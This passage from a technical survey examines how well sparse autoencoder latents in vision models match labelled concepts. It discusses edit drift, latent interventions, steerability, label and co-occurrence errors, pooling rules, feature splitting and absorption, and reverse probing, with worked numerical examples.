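Changing the pattern on a bird's breast should not affect the latents that match the colour of its legs. To check this, Klotz and colleagues examined the set of latents matched to each attribute that an edit was not meant to change. They recorded 1 if the set switched on or off and 0 if it stayed the same. The average was 0.21 on synCUB and 0.12 on synCOCO, with little difference between SAE designs. They describe this drift as low and conclude that it cannot explain the high TAPAScores.

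An average of 0.21 may not be low. It means that about one edit in five switches the matched set of an attribute that should have stayed the same. If the average covers all 310 other CUB attributes, a typical edit switches the matched sets of about 65 of them.

For comparison, if a set is active on a fraction $p$ of photographs, the chance that it is active on exactly one of two unrelated photographs is $2p(1-p)$.

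| Share of photographs on which the set is active | 5% | 12% | 25% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two unrelated photographs differ | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The drift of 0.21 is hard to judge because Klotz and colleagues do not report how often the matched sets are active. If the sets are typically active on about 12% of photographs, editing one attribute disturbs the others as much as swapping in a different bird would. If the sets are active on 40%, the same drift is a sign of considerable stability.

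Some drift is also legitimate. An edit that makes the throat yellow will activate the "yellow" latent described earlier, and with it the set for "yellow crown". The latent doesn't separate the two attributes, but it has responded correctly to the colour. Faulty edits will also add to the drift.

Even large drift does not necessarily inflate TAPAScore, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A bias in one direction would matter more, especially on synCOCO. If removing any object tended to switch latents off, perhaps because the scene then contained less, the score would rise even for latents unrelated to the object. The drift measure cannot detect this bias because it ignores the direction of each change. However, the near-zero scores of untrained SAEs suggest that the bias is small, at least for random latents.

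### Changing the latent instead of the image

TAPAScore tests whether a latent responds to a change in the image, but not whether the vision model, or another model that uses its embeddings, uses what the latent represents. To test that, researchers have to change the latent and see whether the output changes.

A latent can pass one test and fail the other because the tests involve different parts of the SAE. The encoder determines when a latent is active. The effect of changing the latent depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers use that direction. A latent might detect beards reliably while its decoder direction has no influence on the model's answer.

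Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe a way to make such changes:

1. Encode an embedding $x$ as a sparse code $z$ and decode it to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Record the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$.
3. Change one or more latents to get a new code $z'$.
4. Decode the new code.
5. Add the reconstruction error back.
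6. Run the rest of the model on the result and compare its output with the original output.

The constants in the decoder cancel, so the new embedding is

$$x' = x + W_d(z' - z).$$

Setting one latent from 3 to 0 therefore subtracts three times its decoder direction and leaves the rest of the embedding unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Without step 5, a change in the output could come from the reconstruction error instead of the latent.

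In one experiment, Stevens and colleagues suppressed a CLIP latent for blue feathers in a photograph of a blue jay. The predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another, they suppressed a DINOv2 latent for sand. A classifier that labels each part of a scene then labeled the sandy areas "earth, ground" or "water", while its labels for the other areas stayed much the same.

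These examples convincingly show that some latents affect the output in the expected way. But Stevens and colleagues found the latents by hand with an interactive tool, and their evidence consists mostly of individual images, so it doesn't show how common such latents are.

In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) build named concepts into the SAE, so they don't have to search for suitable latents. One part of the code is trained on labels and outlines of each concept, generated by other AI models. The rest is trained without labels, as in an ordinary SAE. They tested the method on classifiers that predict whether a face in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, is male or female. For men misclassified as women, they raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1, and for women misclassified as men, they lowered both scores to 0. This corrected many of the errors. In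 a vision transformer, changing deeper layers worked better, while in a ResNet, changing either shallow or deep layers worked well.

The experiment shows that these concept scores can influence the classifier, but the test is easy to pass. The classifier has only two possible answers and the experiment used only misclassified photographs, so any change large enough to flip the answer counts as a correction. Applying the same changes to correctly classified faces, or changing concepts unrelated to gender by the same amount, would show how specific the effect is. The results also don't carry over directly to ordinary SAEs, whose latents are learned without labels.

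### How many latents have a clear meaning and a matching effect?

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored all 65,536 latents of a Matryoshka SAE trained on CLIP. For interpretability, they used CLIP-Dissect, which automatically gives each latent the best-fitting name from a list of 1,197 visual concepts and scores how well that name fits.

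The steerability test uses LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. LLaVA is given a blank white image, with one latent set to a high value throughout the image, and prompted for a one-word description. The score is the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's answer and the latent's name. A latent named "dishwasher" produced the answer "dishwasher", but one named "rubble" produced "shadow".

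| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |
| Low interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most latents are of little direct use for explanation or control, since only 18.84% score high on both measures. But they count a score as high if it is above the average for this SAE. Many latents would be below average even in an excellent SAE, so the table does not show how many are good enough for a particular purpose.

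In the table, 38.7% of the latents score high on interpretability and 43.9% score high on steerability. If the two scores were independent, 17.0% of latents would be high on both, only slightly less than the actual figure. A clear name therefore barely helps predict whether a latent will steer LLaVA towards that name.

The test itself may be part of the reason, because a white image with one latent set to an extreme value is very different from the model's normal inputs. A latent for a texture may also affect LLaVA without producing a suitable word. The definition of steerability also matters. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) defines it by how much the probabilities of CLIP's answers change when a latent changes, so a latent that reliably produced the wrong word could still be highly steerable.

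Studies of language models have found a similar gap. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), latents whose effect on the output matched their apparent meaning were much better for steering than latents whose activity matched it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared what activates a latent with what changing the latent does. The two differed in meaning for 70.7% of the latents where both could be reliably interpreted. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole SAEs and found almost no relationship between an SAE's interpretability and how much selecting good latents improved its steering (rank correlation −0.07).

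### Both tests on the same latents

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tested eight latents in a network that recognises types of aircraft. The latents responded to parts such as landing gear, cockpits and windows. Each latent was tested on the 50 image patches that activated it most. One set of experiments blurred the patch and its immediate neighbours, and a second set zeroed the latent everywhere in the image.

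| Change | Fall in the score for the correct aircraft | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the area around the top patch | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area of the same image | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the latent to zero | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set a random latent to zero | 0.00 | 0% |

Blurring the selected area also reduced the latent's activation about five times as much as blurring a random area. The latents therefore identified parts of the image that mattered to the classifier, but removing any one of them hardly affected its answer. Sharma suggests that the classifier draws evidence from many latents and locations.

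Some of the difference arises because blurring is the stronger intervention. Blurring nine of the 49 patches destroys everything visible in them, including parts that other latents respond to, while setting one latent to zero removes a single direction. The random latents are also a weak control, because a latent chosen at random is probably already inactive on the image, in which case setting it to zero changes nothing. The study tested only eight latents, all selected by hand, so it cannot show how typical the result is.

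Blurring a wider area had a much larger effect than blurring the top patch alone, so the patch where a latent is most active may not contain all the evidence that activates it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tests this more systematically. It starts with a blank image, adds patches from the original in order of their estimated importance, and measures how quickly the latent's activation recovers. If the estimates correctly identify which patches cause the activation, adding only a few should restore it.

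To connect the two tests, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change a latent by moving the patch embeddings along its decoder direction, then use a separate network to reconstruct an image from them. The images that most activated one latent showed birds with pale tails, but its meaning could also have involved the tail's pose or the bird being in flight. Increasing the latent turned the tail bright white, which suggested that it represented colour.

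Gu and colleagues also fed the reconstructed images back into the vision model to see whether the latent had moved in the intended direction. Single latents in the patch embeddings did so in 64.4% of cases, while random movement would presumably be right about half the time. For latents in the class token, which they steered by changing many patch latents together, the figure was 87.0%. They attribute the failures to limitations of both the SAE and the network that reconstructs the image.

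To test whether the reconstructions help explain latents, a language model was asked which of two similar photographs activated a latent more. On CUB, with DINOv3 embeddings, it was right 64.3% of the time after seeing only photographs that strongly activated the latent. Adding photographs with low activation raised this to 70.3%, and adding the reconstructions as well raised it to 71.4%. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary photographs with low activation.

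## Errors from labels, co-occurrence and pooling

A probe's or latent's score depends on the photographs and their labels as well as the code. Some faults in a labelled dataset raise the score and others lower it, so a reader needs to know which faults are likely.

### Recognising the species instead of the attribute

A probe on CUB can predict an attribute by recognising the species, as in the earlier example of cardinals and red breasts. Suppose the attribute is "yellow belly" and a test set has 200 species with 50 photographs each. In 20 species, 90% of the photographs show a yellow belly, and in the other 180 species 2% do. A probe that recognises every species but ignores belly colour would predict a yellow belly in all 1,000 photographs of the 20 species, and 900 of those predictions would be correct. It would miss the 180 yellow bellies in the other species, and its F1 would be 0.87.

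Species may also be easier to learn than attributes. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared linear classifiers for CUB's attributes, trained on features from a ResNet18, with a model already trained to recognise the species. The median average precision was 65.9% for species and 2.3% for attributes. These figures exaggerate the gap because they are calculated as if every attribute were as rare as a species, appearing in one photograph in 200. For example, a detector that finds 80% of yellow-bellied birds and wrongly flags 10% of other birds has a precision of 47% if one bird in ten has a yellow belly, but only 4% if one in 200 does.

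Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, tested for the shortcut with pictures of birds that have an attribute their species lacks, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator prompted for this bird tended to draw an ordinary blue jay, so they generated two images together from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. The generator makes an image by repeatedly predicting noise and subtracting it. In the early steps, the method averages the two images' noise predictions almost everywhere, which pulls the blue jay towards a yellow crown. It then gradually separates the images and discards the second one.

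For each combination of species and attribute, Bader and colleagues generated 500 images and kept the 50 in which a vision-language model detected the attribute with the highest confidence. People then checked samples and removed unreliable combinations, leaving a dataset of 38,400 images of 33 species in 768 combinations.

They used it to test concept bottleneck models, which here predict species from attributes. The table shows how often each model predicted the attribute added in the new image, and how often it predicted the one that was replaced. "Species labels" means that every photograph of a species gets the attributes that most photographs of that species have.

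| | "Yes" to added attribute | "Yes" to replaced attribute | Accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model, species labels | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Bottleneck model, labels for each photograph | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0% | 79.4% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the added attribute less than half of the time, and they treat half as chance. The comparison between the first two columns is more informative, because a model that rarely answers "yes" can still tell the attributes apart. The separate networks almost always answered "no", which gives fairly high accuracy when most labels are negative. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, clearly responded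 to the change. But the model trained on species labels answered "yes" more often to the attribute that was no longer there than to the added one, as expected if it had recognised the species.

That model's 96.7% accuracy is a warning that it has learned what is typical of each species rather than what is visible in the photograph. The 82.5% for people is how often the label of a single photograph agrees with the majority label for its species. If both figures cover the same photographs, the model must contradict the annotators on at least 14% of the labels.

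Alshami and colleagues later repeated the test with six bottleneck models. The models detected the added attribute in 28–34% of cases and still predicted the attribute it had replaced in 39–50%. Yet five of them had a concept accuracy of 95–96% on ordinary CUB photographs.

CLIP has the same tendency to a lesser degree. Bader and colleagues had CLIP choose the best-fitting description from a group, such as all the crown colours, or "none". The ViT-L/14 version chose the added attribute 45.5% of the time and the original attribute 26.8%, while random choice would give each about 9%. This test compares images with text, so a linear probe might still extract the right attribute from the same embedding. Bader and colleagues did not test SAE latents.

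The shortcut raises scores on any test set with the same species as the training set. One remedy is to hold out whole species, so that the probe has to recognise yellow bellies on species absent from its training data. The species control tasks described earlier and the SUB images can also expose the shortcut. Researchers should also train and test with labels for individual photographs, because the shortcut directly improves a probe's fit to species labels.

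### Objects that appear together

The tennis-court latent imagined in the previous section has a real counterpart. Klotz and colleagues matched the COCO label "sports ball" to a latent in a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents and looked at the four photographs that activated it most strongly. All four showed tennis. Two clearly contained a ball and one had the "sports ball" label, but another had neither the label nor a visible ball. The latent seems to respond to tennis in general.

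Matching may even select a latent that responds to tennis courts over a real ball detector, because balls are small and easy to miss. Suppose 400 photographs contain a ball, 240 of them taken on tennis courts, and another 60 show a court without a ball.

| | Court latent | Ball latent |
|---|---|---|
| Active on photographs with a ball | 240 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Active on photographs without a ball | 60 | 0 |
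| Precision | 80% | 100% |
| Recall | 60% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The court latent gets the highest score, although it doesn't detect balls. Its score would fall sharply on a dataset in which most balls were on football pitches. Co-occurrence therefore raises scores as long as the same things tend to appear together in the test photographs as in the training photographs.

Splitting the errors by context shows that the court latent is active on all 60 empty courts and on none of the 160 balls elsewhere. COCO also labels tennis rackets, so a researcher can check whether the latent matches "tennis racket" better than "sports ball". The edited image pairs in the previous section test the same thing within a single scene.

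Wrong images can result from similar appearance rather than co-occurrence. With the same dictionary size, the top four photographs for "horse" included one of a bench and one of a dog. The dog may have appeared because the latent responds to four-legged animals in general. Giraffes look like little else in COCO, and all four photographs for "giraffe" were correct with both dictionary sizes and both matching methods that Klotz and colleagues compared.

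### Concepts with few examples

For "purple underparts" in CUB, none of the top four photographs showed the attribute. Klotz and colleagues suggest that the SAE was trained on too few examples to learn a latent for it. This is plausible because a latent that improves the reconstruction of only one photograph in 1,000 hardly lowers the average loss, and it competes for a place in the code with latents that are useful far more often.

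If an attribute has no dedicated latent, its best match is likely to be a latent for something more common, which cannot score well. In this 256-latent SAE, the average latent was active on 12.5% of photographs. If an attribute appears in 0.1% of photographs, a latent active that often cannot have an F1 above 0.016, even if it detects every example.

Latents can also score well on rare attributes by chance. Suppose 5 of 5,000 photographs show purple underparts, and an SAE has 1,000 latents that are each active on five random photographs. Each latent has a 0.5% chance of being active on a photograph with purple underparts, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is. That latent would have an F1 of 0.2. Subtracting an untrained SAE's average score corrects for this across all attributes together, but it does not show which matches are due to chance.

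Choosing the latent on half of the photographs and scoring it on the other half removes most chance matches. But with five positive examples, even a fair score is imprecise, because one photograph changes recall by 20 percentage points. Papers should report the number of positive examples beside each score and exclude concepts with only a handful from the average. Generated images could provide more test examples, but they would not give the SAE a latent it never learned.

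### The right colour in the wrong place

Three of the four top photographs for "orange upperparts" had negative labels because the birds' orange plumage was on their underparts. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the matched latents detect the colour without its position. The latents therefore score low on "orange upperparts" even if they are excellent at detecting orange. A researcher can check for this by merging the labels for orange on any part of the bird and recalculating F1. If F1 rises sharply, the latents detect the colour correctly and the errors are only about position.

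One likely cause is that these SAEs received only the class token. The vision model builds this token from all the patches, so it can contain some information about position. But the SAE has to describe the whole scene with about 32 latents. Small objects may contribute too little to the token to activate their own latents, which would lower recall for them in particular.

High concept accuracy does not guarantee that a model uses the right part of the image. Alshami and colleagues estimated how much each pixel contributed to a concept prediction, then measured the share of positive contributions that fell inside the annotated part. On Pascal-Part, a dataset of objects with outlined parts, five of the six bottleneck models had a concept accuracy of 96–97%, but only about 6–7% of the positive contributions came from the right part. On CUB, the share was 26–40%.

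The baseline for these shares is the fraction of the image that the part covers, because contributions spread evenly over the image would give that share. Small parts would therefore get low values even from an even spread. The shares also depend on how contributions are estimated. The figures above come from Grad-CAM, a common method, while a variant called Guided Grad-CAM gave 53–68% on CUB.

### From patches to one number per image

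Training the SAE on patch tokens preserves where each latent fires in the image, but comparing latents with whole-image labels still requires pooling across patches. Every simple pooling rule has a weakness. The table adds two photographs without umbrellas to the earlier example of an umbrella that fills 4 of 256 patches.

| Photograph | Activation | Average | Maximum | Active patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
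| Small umbrella | 1.0 on 4 patches | 0.016 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Large awning, no umbrella | 0.1 on 80 patches | 0.031 | 0.1 | 80 |
| Empty street, one stray response | 1.2 on 1 patch | 0.005 | 1.2 | 1 |

None of the rules ranks the umbrella first. The average and the count favour weak responses over a large area, so they lower recall for small objects. The maximum detects small objects but is also sensitive to every stray response. If a latent wrongly responds to one patch in 1,000, independently from patch to patch, 23% of images with 256 patches will have at least one false response. The maximum therefore tends to raise recall and lower precision. All three rules discard position, so a latent for orange gets the same value whether the colour is on a bird's back or its belly.

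In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) count the tokens in each image on which a latent's activation exceeds a small threshold. Their PatchSAE has 49,152 latents and receives all 196 patch tokens and the class token from the second-to-last layer of a CLIP model. They also keep the activations for each patch as a map of where in the image a latent responds. In two pictures of hens in different styles, the map for one latent highlighted the hen in both.

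Lim and colleagues then tested whether the latents matter for classification. Replacing CLIP's own patch and class tokens with the SAE's reconstructions lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%. Next, for each class, they removed the latents that were active most often in its images. This sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of random latents had little effect until the number was large. Counting how often latents are active can therefore identify ones that matter for whole-image classes. It may work less well for small parts, because a latent that covers more patches gets a higher count.

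In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) use both patches and the whole image. They train one SAE with 8,192 latents on patch tokens and another with 2,048 on the image embedding. They then learn sparse, non-negative weights that predict each image-level latent from the pooled patch-level latents. Ideally, an image-level latent for birds would have positive weights on the patch-level latents for heads, wings and tails.

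They tested this on Part-ImageNet, which has outlines for 40 kinds of object part in 11 broad categories. They found the best-matching latent for each part and each category, then checked whether the table linked the right pairs. Pooling made a large difference to the results.

| Pooling | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| Maximum | 0.900 | 0.225 | 0.360 |
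| Softmax (an average that favours strong activations) | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.689 |

With the maximum, the table had only about nine of the 40 correct links. The experiment tests links between latents rather than object detection, so it does not show that averaging is best for concept probing in general. The three rules also produce numbers on very different scales, and Benou and Riklin Raviv do not describe tuning each one separately.

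Counting how often latents occur together gave an F1 of 0.714, compared with 0.893 for the learned table. Counting had lower recall (0.625), so it missed many real parts. With DINOv2 instead of CLIP, the F1 was 0.526 for counting and 0.741 for the learned table.

Benou and Riklin Raviv also compared activation maps with outlined regions. Locality measures how well the maps align with the regions, and consistency measures whether the same latents respond to the same concept in different images. Impurity is high when a latent's activity spreads over several kinds of region.

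| | PatchSAE | Local-global SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Locality, Part-ImageNet | 32.2 | 49.1 |
| Locality, COCO-Stuff | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| Consistency, Part-ImageNet | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| Consistency, COCO-Stuff | 12.7 | 21.1 |
| Impurity, Part-ImageNet | 0.353 | 0.206 |
| Impurity, COCO-Stuff | 0.663 | 0.406 |

The local-global SAE does better than PatchSAE on every measure, but the reason is unclear because the two also enforce sparsity differently. PatchSAE uses an L1 penalty, while the local-global SAE uses BatchTopK with an average of 12 active latents per patch. Comparing the local-global SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE trained on the same patches would show how much the link to the image-level latents adds.

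Position also matters for naming latents. CLIP-Dissect compares a latent's activity with descriptions of whole images, so it may name a latent for licence plates "car". Benou and Riklin Raviv changed the method to compare activity and descriptions patch by patch. To test the naming separately from the SAE, they treated the outlines of the 40 parts as the activations of perfect latents. The original method named 37.5% of the parts correctly and gave 27.5% the name of the whole object. The new method named 45% correctly and gave 20% the name of the whole object, a small improvement of three parts out of 40 on each measure.

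### Changing the labelled dataset

Training a probe on different labelled photographs can change it almost completely, even when it scores well. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed this with a ResNet18 scene classifier. They kept the network fixed and took concept labels from either ADE20K (19,733 images) or Pascal (10,103 images).

Network Dissection was used to label 123 neurons, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal. Sixty neurons received very different labels from the two datasets. One was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal. Polysemantic neurons could explain such cases, but a neuron's score for the other dataset's concept was usually below the method's cut-off.

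They then trained linear classifiers for 32 concepts, as in TCAV, and compared the directions from the two datasets. The classifiers worked well on their own datasets, with a mean AUC of 0.92 for ADE20K and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, and for "rock" it was −0.02.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in the datasets' contents. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. A classifier's direction depends on everything that helps separate positive from negative examples, including the background. If most dogs in one dataset are indoors and most other images are outdoors, "indoors" becomes part of the direction for "dog".

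The two classifiers may detect the same thing even if their similarity is low. When many directions carry the same information, two classifiers can rely on different ones and still give similar answers. Testing each classifier on the other dataset would show how much of its accuracy carries over.

SAE latents have an advantage here because their directions do not depend on the concept labels. A new labelled dataset can change which latent best matches a concept, but not what any latent responds to. Lim and colleagues found that PatchSAE latents learned from ImageNet retrieved images of the same concept from other datasets that contained it. When a dataset did not contain the concept, the activations were low or the retrieved images made no sense. This evidence is mainly example images. Classifiers trained on sparse codes can still transfer poorly, as shown by the fall in probe accuracy on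 ImageNet-R reported earlier.

A score measured on one dataset will usually overestimate performance on another. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled photographs that resemble the vision model's training data. That is hard for CLIP, whose training images came from across the internet. A more practical check is to choose the latent or train the probe on one dataset, then test it on another with labels for the same concept.

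### Missing and wrong labels

Some apparent errors are mistakes by the annotators. The top photographs that Klotz and colleagues retrieved for "striped breast" fitted the concept, although one showed only part of the pattern. Another was clearly mislabelled, so a correct response counted as a false positive.

Labels in CUB often vary within a species. Bader and colleagues looked at 17 attributes in the species that usually have them and found that only 57.5% of the photographs had the expected label. Some of this variation is real, because males and females can differ and a branch may hide the breast. The rest comes from annotators who overlooked an attribute or disagreed about it. In the SUB images, by comparison, reviewers judged 98.9% of the attributes to be correct.

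Suppose a latent for striped breasts is active on exactly the 100 photographs that show a striped breast, but 30 of these are mislabeled as negative. The measured precision is 70/100 = 0.70, although the true precision is 1. Every photograph with a positive label activates the latent, so recall is still 1, and the F1 is 0.82. Mistakes in the other direction lower recall instead. If all 100 labels were right but another 30 photographs without a striped breast had positive labels, precision would be 1 and recall would be 100/130 = 0.77.

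Random mistakes like these lower the score of a good latent. Systematic mistakes can also make a worse latent look better. Suppose the annotators noticed the stripes on all 70 sparrows but missed them on 30 other birds. A latent that is active only on striped sparrows would then match the labels perfectly.

| | Latent for all striped breasts | Latent for striped sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Measured precision | 0.70 | 1.00 |
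| Measured recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Measured F1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| True F1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Matching would choose the sparrow latent. Checking the labels would help, but adding photographs with the same kind of mistake would not. If a reviewer looks at the 30 apparent false positives and finds stripes in 27 of them, the precision of the first latent rises from 0.70 to 0.97. Rechecking only the apparent false positives can never lower the score, so the reviewer should also check some of the photographs on which the latent seemed to be right, without knowing which group each photograph comes from.

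## Concepts that do not sit in one latent or one direction

A concept test can fail even without the problems with photographs and labels described in the previous section. The SAE may have split the concept among several latents or merged it with another concept, or the vision model may not encode the concept along a single direction.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Klotz and colleagues list three ways SAEs rearrange concepts: feature splitting, feature absorption and feature composition. As an example of splitting, suppose 100 of the 1,000 photographs in a dataset show birds, and each of three latents activates on a separate subset of those 100.

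| Photographs | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 songbirds | Active | – | – |
| 35 water birds | – | Active | – |
| 25 birds of prey | – | – | Active |
| 900 without birds | – | – | – |

Larger dictionaries often split concepts more finely, but this depends on the method. Choi and colleagues found a latent for golden retrievers in a ConSDL dictionary of 3,072 latents trained on CLIP. In a dictionary of 12,288 latents, six latents for features such as fur, tails and muzzles had similar directions. ReLU and TopK SAEs had almost the same retriever latent at both sizes.

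For absorption, suppose ten species have latents of their own, and the general "bird" latent switches off on them.

| Photographs | "Bird" latent | Ten species latents |
|---|---|---|
| 60 birds of other species | Active | – |
| 40 birds of the ten species (4 of each) | – | One active |
| 900 without birds | – | – |

In feature composition, the SAE learns a single latent for a combination of concepts that often occur together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Similarly, an SAE trained on street images from a city where most buses are red could learn a latent for "red bus".

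| Photographs | "Red bus" latent | "Red" latent | "Bus" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 red buses | Active | – | – |
| 120 other red objects | – | Active | – |
| 10 buses of other colours | – | – | Active |
| 790 others | – | – | – |

The next table gives the F1 that each test would reach on these examples, if the sparse probes choose the best latents.

| Test | "Bird", split | "Bird", absorbed | "Bus", composed | "Red", composed |
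|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-latent probe or one-to-one matching | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Matching with up to three latents | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five-latent probe | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The full probe cannot reveal any of these problems. The five-latent probe misses some birds only in the absorption example, where ten different latents cover the gaps. Composition can go unnoticed even with one latent, because the "bus" latent reaches an F1 of 0.94 even though it responds only to red buses. Editing an image to repaint the bus would reveal this.

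*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) counts a concept as split if adding one more latent to a sparse probe raises its F1 by more than 0.03. All three cases here would count as split by that test. A second latent raises the F1 from 0.57 to 0.86 for the split birds, from 0.75 to 0.78 for the absorbed ones and from 0.75 to 1.00 for "red". To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to look at what else the latents respond to.

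*Tree SAE* (2026) measures composition by taking the highest cosine similarity between each latent's direction and any other latent's direction, then averaging across latents. If the directions for "red" and "bus" are at right angles, a "red bus" direction halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each. Duplicate latents would also raise the average, so a high value does not necessarily indicate composition.

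### Evidence for absorption

Absorption lets an SAE reconstruct an embedding just as accurately with fewer active latents. Suppose "bird" and "owl" have directions at right angles, and the embedding of an owl photograph contains one unit of each. With a separate latent for each direction, both latents are active and their activations sum to 2. If the owl latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same embedding alone, with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. This reduces both the number of active latents and the L1 penalty.

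Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, a four-latent SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became a mixture of both.

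They then looked for absorption in language models, using the first letter of a word as the concept. In Gemma-2-2B, one latent detected words starting with "s" with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's ability to spell the word far more than removing any other. This effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, so the latent carried information about the first letter.

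To measure how common this is, they looked for words that a linear probe classified correctly but every matched latent missed. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had a much larger effect on the spelling than any other latent, and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out words that several latents absorb together and cases where the main latent fires only weakly.

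*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes part of this account. It examined 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs and concluded that they often do not represent a narrower version of the general concept. In one case involving the letter "s", only 56% of the 4,379 tokens that activated a latent started with it. In vision, a latent for flight might fire instead of the "bird" latent on photographs of flying birds, but also fire on aeroplanes. Adding it to a matched set would then recover the missed birds but add false positives.

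The conditions for absorption exist in vision models, since Olson and colleagues found latents in DINOv2 for both broad and narrow concepts. Grandien and colleagues measured absorption in SAEs trained on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encodings of Gemma-4. They used hierarchies of latents that usually fire together, and checked how often each general latent was active and how its strength varied. Matryoshka SAEs reduced hard absorption, in which the general latent switches off, but not the soft form described earlier.

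This measure differs from Chanin and colleagues' absorption rate because it uses no labels and would never link a "bird" latent that always switched off for owls to the owl latent. In the extreme case of MP-SAE, whose training discourages similar latents from firing together, the measure found no links on CLIP. A closer equivalent would take bird photographs that a linear probe classifies correctly but on which the "bird" latent does not fire, then test whether removing another latent makes the probe fail.

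### Clear clusters that a linear probe misses

Sometimes the problem lies in the embedding. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, give an example in which red and blue squares and circles form four separate clusters in a plane. A linear probe always gets the shape right but gets the colour right only half of the time. This arrangement has that property:

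| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Blue squares | Red circles |
| Bottom | Red squares | Blue circles |

A vertical line separates the shapes, but no straight line separates the colours, because each colour occupies two opposite corners. A line that cuts off one corner would classify the colours with 75% accuracy. Logistic regression does not find this line, because its loss on this symmetrical pattern is lowest when all the weights are zero.

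Laina and colleagues solve the problem by predicting in the other direction:

1. Sort the embeddings into a fixed number of clusters.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict each image's cluster from all of its labels.
3. On held-out images, estimate how much the labels reveal about the cluster:

$$I = H(\text{cluster}) - H(\text{cluster} \mid \text{labels}).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty. Four equally common clusters have an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the shape removes 1 bit, and also knowing the colour removes the other. The ordinary linear probe found no usable information about colour.

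A model can get a high reverse probing score even if it represents only "red square" and "red circle", and not "red" by itself. The score also rises with the number of clusters, so comparisons between models need the same number. Clusters follow the largest differences between embeddings, so reverse probing could miss a small attribute such as leg colour, even if an ordinary probe could read it. Laina and colleagues used reverse probing to rank self-supervised vision models, and the ranking was similar but not identical to the one from linear probes.

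An SAE could make the colours linearly readable by learning one latent for each corner. A full probe would then add the two red latents. Each alone would have an F1 of only 0.67 for "red", as in splitting.

### Pose and position

Pose varies continuously, so a label such as "facing left" needs an arbitrary cutoff. Suppose a model encodes the direction an animal faces as a point on a circle, all directions are equally common, and "facing left" covers the 90° centred on exactly left. An SAE could describe the circle with four broad latents centred 90° apart, each active over 180° and strongest in the middle of its range, or with twelve narrow latents, each active over 30°, three of which together exactly cover "facing left".

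| Test for "facing left" | Four broad latents | Twelve narrow latents |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Matching with up to three latents | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| One-latent probe | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Full probe | 1.00 | 1.00 |

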